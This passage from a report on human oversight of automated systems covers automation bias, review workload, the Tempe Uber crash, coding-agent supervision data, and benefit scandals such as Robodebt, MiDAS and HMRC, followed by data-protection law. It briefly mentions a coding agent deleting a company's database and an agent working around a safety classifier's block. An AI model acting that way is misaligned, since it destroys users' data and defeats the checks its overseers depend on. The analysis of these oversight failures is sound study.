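Automation also gives operators less practice. Bainbridge observed that a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Yet the operator has to take over when something is wrong with the process, and the job then requires unusual actions and more skill than normal.

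The same thing could happen at the benefits agency. If the program handles every ordinary claim, officials see only the difficult ones, such as a claimant with three casual jobs and a disputed separation. They must judge these without the daily practice that used to teach them what a normal claim looks like. Officials who join later may never get that practice.

Mitchell and colleagues think AI agents now have this effect on the people who supervise them, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their evidence is suggestive but thin. It includes developers' accounts of losing concentration, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a very different task from supervising an agent. They also respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. A search engine, they argue, returns results for a person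 to evaluate, whereas an agent carries out a plan that the person has to follow as it unfolds. This is a good reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't show how much.

### Do reviewers notice errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It leads to errors of commission, when people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem the machine did not flag. An official makes an error of commission by confirming a wrongful suspension, and an error of omission by never opening a file because the program raised no alarm.

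The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The benefits agency could create the same problem by letting officials confirm a suspension with one click but requiring a written justification to cancel it.

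Medical studies have found larger effects. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice made 223 healthcare professionals ten times as likely to decide correctly in a simulated diagnosis, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help. (The factor of ten presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.) *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong.

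The most detailed figures come from an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table combines the published figures in proportion to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.

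| Who decided | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |
| Nobody: accept every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The very experienced radiologists did barely better than someone who accepted every suggestion. The other two groups added more errors than they removed, because they overruled about a fifth of the correct suggestions and missed most of the wrong ones.

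These percentages don't carry over directly to a hospital, because the researchers made 30% of the suggestions wrong and deliberately won the readers' trust beforehand. But the experiment does show that an organisation can't assume what share of errors its reviewers will notice. The careful officials in the invented benefits example noticed 60%, more than even the most experienced radiologists did in this experiment.

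Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a randomised simulation of breast imaging with 20 trainee radiologists, in which the odds of automation bias were about eleven times lower with more training (odds ratio 0.09). Because there were so few participants, and they read written cases instead of images, the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

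### Do they have time?

If an agency employs two full-time reviewers to check 200,000 decisions a year, they have about one minute for each. Spending ten minutes on each decision would take about twenty reviewers. The agency is unlikely to hire that many if it bought the program to cut staff.

Agents make human review harder by producing plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can read them. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention.

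The volume can be extreme in war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran. One reviewer working without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each target, while a hundred reviewers dividing the targets between them would have had more than two hours for each. The number of reviewers is not known, so readers can't tell from the reported pace how carefully anyone checked.

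One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and its cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. If outdated intelligence was the cause, a reviewer with more time would still have needed a newer source to catch the error.

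### Do they understand the case, and can they say no?

A common answer to automation bias is to have the system explain its decisions. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task unaided. An explanation such as "declared income differs from payroll by £412" helps an official who can open both records. If the official has no access to the payroll file, it only makes the decision sound well founded.

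Understanding an agent is harder still, because its actions can differ from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code that passed its tests was correct. These shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

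Some reviewers understand the case but can't change the outcome. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a person to satisfy a formal requirement but make no real provision for that person's judgement. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The system may lack an override button, or a manager may count cases closed per hour, so that every override makes the reviewer look slow.

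Reviewers may also override a system too readily. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice. The judges clearly had the power to disagree with the tool, but this does not show that their own decisions were better. An organisation that counts overrides as proof of good oversight would overlook whether they improved decisions.

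### A test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

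| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | The sensors detected the woman, but the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. | Was looking down towards her phone |
| 3.9 | The car left a bend, and an attentive driver could now have seen the woman. | Was still looking down |
| 1.2 | The software determined that a collision was imminent and held back braking for one second, partly to let the operator take over. | Was still looking down, and looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
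| 0.2 | The delay ended, but the software was designed not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash. | Had not yet taken control |
| 0.02 | The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h). | Began to steer |

An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time. This operator streamed a television programme throughout the trip and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, as well as the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

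The operator met several of the usual conditions for good oversight. She had completed three weeks of training, had the authority to take over, and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. But the NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails, and concludes that "humans are very poor at this task".

Uber's design depended on the operator, but the company had removed other protections. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two operators to one, and the remaining operator also had to log events on a tablet. Cameras pointed at the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid interference between it and Uber's own driving system. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking active. The car avoided the collision in 17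 of them and hit at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

After the crash, Uber changed the radar frequency and left Volvo's automatic braking on. It put a second operator back in each car, added a camera that raises an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift.

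### Can review make a flawed system look safe?

Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm even when agencies follow them. People cannot provide the oversight the rules expect, so the reviewer's presence legitimises faulty algorithms without fixing them and helps vendors and agencies avoid accountability. Similarly, the presence of Uber's operator in Tempe helped to justify testing an unfinished system on public roads.

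Green proposes moving the main check from individual reviewers to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, partly agree. They think an overseer without training, competence or authority could be worse than none, but they would keep overseers as part of a structure of "institutionalised distrust" in which auditors, users and affected communities also examine the system. CDT's *Humans in the Loop* (2025), a guide to oversight of AI in public benefits, likewise recommends involving people in individual decisions and giving benefit recipients a say in how agencies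 use AI. It also acknowledges how little research there is on what oversight should look like in practice.

Green's claim that people can't do the job is too sweeping, since the cardiologists mostly could. Approval before launch also can't catch a payroll file that arrives corrupted two years later, and a public consultation can become as much of a formality as a signature. Despite these objections, an agency that proposes a reviewer as its safeguard should still have to show how many errors that reviewer catches.

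### How people supervise AI agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people oversaw Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can have it approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

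Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company therefore opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action. It argues that such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene.

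Anthropic sells the agent, and fewer approvals make it more convenient to use, so the company has an interest in this conclusion. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same data less favourably, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Interruptions nearly doubled, but about 91% of turns still ran without one.

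In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections 32% of the time, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time. Other users wanted to do the next step themselves. An interruption is therefore weak evidence that somebody caught a dangerous mistake, and the study doesn't count the mistakes that nobody caught. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that software is unusually easy to check.

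High approval rates are just as hard to interpret. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people approve 93% of agents' permission requests. People may have stopped reading the requests, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% if that share were harmless.

The data show that many experienced users don't approve every action, so a rule requiring them to would be hard to enforce. That doesn't mean monitoring is safe enough to replace approval. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, too little time for a user watching the screen to reliably stop it.

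Some companies now have software do part of the human reviewer's job. Cursor, which makes the coding agent that PocketOS was using, offers a mode in which an AI classifier examines actions that simpler rules don't settle. It blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and explains why to the agent, which can often find a narrower or safer way to proceed. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. These figures come from Cursor and measure convenience better than safety, because they leave out the dangerous actions that the classifier allowed. An agent that tries another way after a block may also have found a way around the check.

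### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse those outputs and intervene in the system's operation.

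The article is unusual in naming automation bias in the law itself, but being aware of the bias protects people only modestly against it. Mitchell and colleagues note that such frameworks barely address whether people can meet these demands at every decision. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act treats oversight as effective without evidence and leaves standards bodies to define meaningful oversight. Even if a provider supplied a clear display and an override button, a deployer could still give the official only one minute to review each case.

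Researchers have proposed conditions that fill some of this gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends overseers who know they may override the system, whose training includes cases where it was wrong, and who face no career penalty for slowing things down. They should also see the system's confidence and its limits when they make the decision. Gaube and colleagues add that one person is rarely enough. Someone has to correct individual outputs, someone else has to look for trends across thousands of them, and a compliance officer has to enforce the rules.

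### Testing the reviewer

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other. One way to test it is to plant known errors among real cases and count how many the reviewer catches. If officials at the benefits agency caught 12 of 50 planted errors, the agency could estimate that they notice 24% of errors.

Planted errors must resemble real ones, and the agency has to remove any that get through before a claimant loses money. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend the method for agents, suggest giving reviewers who miss an error a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which a manager could use to rank staff.

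The evidence for the main ways of supporting or replacing a reviewer is uneven.

| Measure | Evidence so far | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer decides before seeing the AI's answer | Tested in experiments, which found less over-reliance | People prefer designs that don't require it |
| Expertise and training | Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better | They still followed or misjudged more than half of them |
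| Breaks, rotation and practice without AI | Proposed from research on other kinds of automation | Their effect on the supervision of AI agents |
| An automated critic | Matched human judgement closely in one medical study | It may share the system's errors |
| An independent automatic brake | Volvo's simulations, and closed-course tests that replicated the Tempe crash | It works only for hazards that engineers have defined |
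| Approval only for risky or irreversible acts | Proposed; usage data suggest that the workload is manageable | Something has to recognise those acts |
| Narrow permissions and a way to undo | Engineers can test directly whether a limit or a restore works | The agent may do harm within its limits |

The finding on deciding first comes from experiments by Buçinca and colleagues. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) calls this method the best-studied countermeasure of its kind. An official would record whether to suspend a payment before seeing the program's recommendation. This takes about as long as doing the whole job by hand, so it makes most sense for a few serious decisions, or for a sample of cases that keeps the official in practice.

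*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes an automated critic, a language model that assessed responses to patients' questions around the time of surgery. Its verdicts closely approximated those of physicians, but the paper cautions that when one AI system evaluates another, their errors may be correlated. An automated critic, like any other check, therefore needs information from outside the system it is checking.

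Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions looks practical, based on Anthropic's figures. In its sample of nearly a million actions by agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so people would review about one action in 125 and would have time to read it properly. But Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see everything that happened after each one. An agent may also misjudge what its command will affect, as at PocketOS, so the software that carries out the command, not the agent, should trigger the request for approval.

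Narrow permissions and a way to undo mistakes still work when the reviewer is tired, absent or wrong. The benefits agency could limit its program to preparing suspensions and have each one take effect two weeks after a letter to the claimant. The claimant often knows best whether the figures are right. But this arrangement makes the person with the most to lose responsible for part of the checking, and it protects only those who receive the letter, understand it and reply in time.

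## What happens to the people affected by the decisions?

When nobody corrects a wrong automated decision, the person it affects usually has to discover the error, prove it, and live with the consequences in the meantime. How much harm this does depends on the software, the procedures around it and the person's circumstances. Public bodies in Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and Britain have each harmed thousands of people this way.

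### People missing from the operator's figures

The benefits agency is the customer for the overnight program, and the officials who run the program are its users. The agency can cancel the contract and an official can report a fault, but the claimants can do neither. Some affected people, such as a claimant's children or a landlord waiting for rent, have no dealings with the agency.

An analysis written from the agency's side tends to miss the people affected by its decisions, because the agency's records cover payments stopped, cases closed and money saved. In those records, a claimant who was entitled to the money but gave up trying to prove it looks the same as one who was cheating.

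In 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, began a large search of travel records for parents claiming Child Benefit from abroad. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC expected eligible parents to face only a small administrative burden. It had estimated a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, but it couldn't tell the auditors how long parents had waited on average to get their payments back.

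An analyst can avoid this by listing the claimants' losses, including the weeks they spend without money and the debts they run up, separately from the agency's. The agency also needs to find out why some people never reply to its letters.

### Two screening questions

In *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, Steimers and Schneider first check whether a system's decisions can affect people or organisations, and whether the system has information that distinguishes between individuals or groups. If either answer is no, they assume that the system poses no high risk of discrimination. Otherwise, the analyst works out who could be at a disadvantage, which may include companies, such as sellers in an online marketplace.

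The test covers only discrimination. A factory press that can't tell people apart can still crush a hand, and a program that applies the same faulty arithmetic to every claimant can harm them all equally. A yes to the first question is therefore enough reason to analyse harm to people. The second question helps decide whether the analysis should also cover fairness.

Information can also distinguish groups indirectly. Some people in Northern Ireland fly out from a local airport but return through the Republic of Ireland and across the land border, so HMRC's flight records contained no return journey for them. HMRC's chief executive reported in a letter to Parliament that 744 of the 826 people investigated in Northern Ireland (90%) were eligible after all, compared with about 61% for the scheme as a whole (Marks, 2026).

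Predictive equality, one of the fairness measures that Steimers and Schneider list, requires the same false positive rate for each group. HMRC's figures aren't enough to tell whether the scheme met this requirement, because the rate also depends on how many eligible parents in each place the scheme never flagged. But a gap of this size is a good reason to investigate.

### From a wrong decision to a personal loss

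Suppose an employer files another worker's wages under a claimant's number, and the overnight program suspends the claimant's monthly payment of £400. An official with both records open could correct the mistake in minutes, but several things can turn it into a serious loss.

The claimant may learn of the suspension only when her rent payment fails. The letter that follows may give only "a change in your circumstances" as the reason. She then has to prove that she did not earn the wages, although the agency and the employer hold the records that would show who did. If she appeals, her benefit may stay suspended during the appeal. By the time it is decided, she may have borrowed money, fallen behind with the rent or missed work to collect documents.

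Asking first and suspending later also costs money. If 40% of flagged claimants are not entitled to the £400, one extra month of payments costs the agency an average of £160 per flagged case, some of which it can recover. Suspending first withholds £400 from each of the other 60%, who are entitled to it.

### Why the same error costs some people more

Imagine that two claimants each miss two monthly payments of £400. A month after the second, the agency pays each of them the full £800 and records both errors as fully corrected. One claimant has £3,000 in savings and loses little except time. The other has no savings and takes out a £400 short-term loan each time she misses a payment. British rules cap the cost of such loans at 0.8% of the borrowed sum per day, so borrowing £400 for 60 days and another £400 for 30 days could cost her £288.

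Getting an error corrected also takes skills and help that some people have more of than others. A claimant who reads official letters easily and knows an adviser may get a wrongly stopped payment back in a week. Someone who is ill or doesn't read the language well may miss the deadline and lose a benefit they were entitled to. Benefits agencies deal with many people in this position, so the average loss per error in the general population would underestimate the loss among their claimants.

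### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's welfare agency adjusted many benefits according to what the person had earned each fortnight. The tax office had earnings figures from employers, but these covered longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt, a scheme that began as a pilot in 2015, spread those earnings evenly over the fortnights and treated any difference from the person's own declarations as a possible debt.

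Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of a year, loses the job, and correctly claims a benefit while earning nothing in the second half. Averaging the income over the year gives A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100 (a simplified rule), the student seems to have received A$200 too much in each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit. The agency then demands A$2,600 that the student does not owe.

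Before Robodebt, officials could ask employers for detailed pay records. The scheme left it to recipients to provide these, and some had to find payslips from years earlier. If they didn't provide them, the agency used their average income instead.

The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. An error rate would mean little here, because an average alone couldn't prove any of these debts, even when the person did owe something.

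Successful appeals did not stop the scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard them, decided several times that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government didn't challenge these decisions in court, but it didn't change its method either. The tribunal didn't publish the decisions, so other recipients couldn't learn from them. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had raised doubts about the method's legality as early as 2014. The commission also heard from the families of people who had died by suicide after receiving demands for repayment.

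### MiDAS in Michigan

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began letting its new system, MiDAS, decide whether people had committed fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' declarations with employers' records and sometimes spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt later did with annual figures. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to allegations that a federal appeals court set out in 2019, many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking, and MiDAS could make a finding of fraud if the claimant didn't answer within ten days.

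The agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. A supposed overpayment of $1,000 could therefore become a debt of $5,000 before interest, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

After claimants sued, the agency reviewed its fraud findings. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them with no human involvement, and 85% were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false, although some of the people accused may have been overpaid through an honest mistake. The agency stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015, completed its review in 2017, and refunded about $21 million.

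Staff involvement was a poor safeguard, since nearly half of the findings that involved staff were still wrong. The difference between the two error rates doesn't prove that staff involvement halved the errors, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found that one factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials couldn't see why the model had given an application a high score, so they couldn't check whether the reason was sound.

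The model only selected people for examination, and much of the harm came from what officials did next. They demanded the whole benefit back over small faults in the paperwork. A parent who had received €12,000 but couldn't prove paying a €200 share of the childcare bill might have to repay all €12,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

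The national ombudsman criticised the administration in 2017 for its treatment of 232 families whose payments it had stopped in 2014. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee described the affair as an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. That number doesn't measure the model's error rate, because many parents came under suspicion in other ways, for example when investigators suspected their childminding agency.

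### Child Benefit and travel records in Britain

HMRC piloted its scheme in 2024. The Home Office matched airline data with benefit records to find claimants who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then checked for signs that these claimants were still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost money. For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It considered the employment check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after it had suspended payments.

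The airline data recorded intended journeys, including some that nobody made. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who seemed to have emigrated but had not taken their flight, because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. HMRC stopped another father's payments and asked him to complete a 12-page form because it had no record of his return from a five-day holiday in Vienna, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. The National Audit Office found that parents who had travelled within the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

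HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries before it paused the scheme in October. Marks reported that by late July 2026 HMRC had closed about 23,700 of them and confirmed that about 14,400 of the parents were eligible. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a lower figure of "over 8000", probably because it leaves out parents whom HMRC cleared through their employment records.

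These problems were corrected much faster than those in the older cases. HMRC changed its procedure within two to four weeks of the first problems, accepted confirmation by telephone, and backdated the payments. It had completed about 76% of the eligible parents' enquiries by mid-November and 93% by the end of December.

HMRC told the auditors that complaints and compensation had remained low. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, or about £63 each. But parents had to show financial loss or distress to receive anything, so these payments are a poor measure of the harm the suspensions caused.

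Since March 2026, HMRC has checked employment records and given parents a month to reply before suspending a payment. The selection still wrongly flagged eligible parents in slightly more than half of the roughly 650 cases closed under this procedure, but eligible parents who reply in time no longer lose any money.

### Fixed rules and learning systems

The Dutch model learned from past cases. Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules, and HMRC's scheme matched one set of records against another.

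| Programme | What counted as evidence | Why it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Earnings averaged over a longer period | People's earnings vary from fortnight to fortnight |
| MiDAS | Mismatched records and unanswered questionnaires | Neither proves an intention to deceive |
| Dutch childcare benefits | A high risk score, followed by faults in paperwork | Neither proves fraud |
| HMRC | A flight out with no recorded flight back | People cancel trips or return by another route |

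Machine learning created extra problems in the Netherlands, where the model used nationality and officials couldn't see how it reached its results. But replacing a learning system with simple rules would not remove the main source of risk, which is that each of these public bodies acted on weak evidence and left the affected person to disprove it. An analyst should therefore ask what an agency accepts as proof before asking what kind of software it uses.

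Which laws can help people depends partly on whether the software learns. A program that only applies rules written by officials may fall outside the EU's AI Act, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated processing of personal data in either case.

### What counts as "solely automated"?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about a person that are based "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing them a benefit or online credit. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

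An organisation can't escape these limits by adding a reviewer who approves everything. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* that European data protection authorities require meaningful human involvement and don't count a token review.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated people's scores and left lending decisions to the banks. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, two companies could avoid the article by having one calculate the score and the other announce the result.

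If the benefits agency bought fraud scores from a supplier and its officials nearly always followed them, the supplier's scoring could fall under Article 22 even though an official signed every suspension. It is less clear whether Article 22 would apply if officials followed the scores in, say, 70% of cases.

Benefit claimants may have less protection than bank customers. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, as a bank might, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A government can instead pass a law that authorises automated benefit decisions. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them.

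Enforcement is also slow. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts without human involvement between 2018 and 2022, over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has ended the practice and appealed against the fine. Drivers who lost their accounts in 2018 waited up to eight years for this decision, and the fine doesn't replace their lost earnings.

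### The right to an explanation

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice explained what this means in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case of February 2025, which arose after a mobile phone company refused someone a contract because of an automated credit check. The organisation has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. If the organisation claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the organisation's interest in secrecy.

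A useful explanation for the claimant with someone else's wages on her record would include the employer, the month and the amount, so that she could see at once that she had never worked there. A risk score of 0.83 would not give her anything to dispute.

An explanation is a limited remedy because it usually comes after the decision, often only on request, and does not restore a lost payment. To request one, people also have to suspect that a program was involved. Rijo notes that most people find out by using their right to request the data that an organisation holds about them.

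### Changes in Britain and the EU

The UK moved away from the EU's approach on 5 February 2026, when its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now automate significant decisions in most circumstances, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards help people who notice an error and have time to challenge it, but an organisation can still suspend a payment before they do.

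The EU may loosen its rule on automated decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which organisations may make such decisions. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

The proposed changes to the GDPR are not yet law. They are moving separately from the AI Act amendments, which took effect in July 2026. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Any part of the text could still change. Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 of the GDPR applies.

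*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study by the European Trade Union Institute, which concludes that the wider package would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used requests for their own data to defend their rights, so narrower access could make cases like theirs harder to bring.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using them. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system, and how they will handle complaints. HMRC's scheme had no formal assessment of this kind when it dropped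 the early employment check.

The article doesn't require most private employers that use AI to select job applicants to make the assessment. Deployers that do have to make it must notify the authority of the results but don't need its approval, and they have no firm duty to consult the people affected.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and it covers most of those systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, the right also covers decisions in which an official played a real part, so a Dutch parent could use it to ask about a risk score that an official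 had considered. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Deployers don't have to carry out Article 27 assessments before 2 December 2027, the postponed date for Annex III uses. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably be of little use before then.

### Are human decisions better?

Human officials make mistakes too, and their decisions can depend heavily on which official handles the case. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) reported that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and 88% with another. A program with fixed rules gives the same answer to the same facts, but it can be consistently wrong, as Robodebt was.

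Formulas often predict better than experts. Grove and colleagues (2000) compared the two across 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts were clearly better in only a small minority of studies.

Automated decisions can also be less biased than human ones. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated bail decisions in New York City and estimated that an algorithm could cut the number of people in jail by up to 42% without increasing crime, and also reduce racial disparities. They had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In mortgage lending, Bartlett and colleagues (2019) found that lenders' algorithms still charged Black and Latino borrowers more than comparable white borrowers, but discriminated about 40% less than lenders who dealt with customers face to face.

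In HMRC's pilot, which combined travel-record matching with a proper employment check, about 61% of enquiries found ineligible parents, compared with 50% for HMRC's other Child Benefit checks. The pilot's enquiries therefore troubled fewer eligible parents for each ineligible parent they found than the usual methods did.

### Comparing the whole process

To judge whether a program is better for claimants than the officials it replaces, an analyst has to compare how many people each process reaches and how long its errors last, as well as how often it makes them. In the invented figures below, the program is more accurate than the officials but leaves claimants without money for 24 times as many weeks in total.

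| Invented process | Cases a year | Wrongly suspended | Weeks to correct | Total weeks without payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 20,000 | 5% | 2 | 2,000 |
| Program, slow correction | 200,000 | 2% | 12 | 48,000 |
| Program, fast correction | 200,000 | 2% | 2 | 8,000 |

Even with fast correction, the program causes four times as much hardship as the officials, because it examines ten times as many people. The agency would have to weigh this against the extra overpayments the program finds. It should also break the total down by group, since an acceptable average could hide a high error rate in one place, such as Northern Ireland, where nine in ten of HMRC's enquiries concerned eligible parents.

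Speed can help claimants too. If the agency also used a program to approve straightforward new claims, and 50,000 people each waited three weeks less as a result, together they would spend 150,000 fewer weeks without payment. HMRC similarly used automation to repair its mistake. By mid-November 2025, a simplified employment check had automatically restored payments to about 40% of the eligible parents.

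It is probably better to automate approvals and restorations of benefits before suspensions, because a mistaken approval at first costs the agency money, and the agency can bear that more easily than a household can bear a missed payment. But if the agency discovers the mistake years later and demands everything back at once, the claimant can end up with the kind of debt that ruined Dutch parents. An agency that automates approvals also needs to find its mistakes early and limit how quickly it recovers the money.

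## Who answers for a decision that no person made?

When an official wrongly stops a benefit payment, the claimant can ask why, and a manager can find out whether the official was careless. If a system stops the payment without human control, there may be nobody who can explain the decision and nobody who was careless. Philosophers have debated since 2004 whether this leaves some harms for which no one is to blame. Such harms do exist, but they are rarer than the argument for them suggests. The risk of further harm depends more on whether anyone has the duty and the means to prevent it than on finding someone to blame.

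### A case in which everyone was careful

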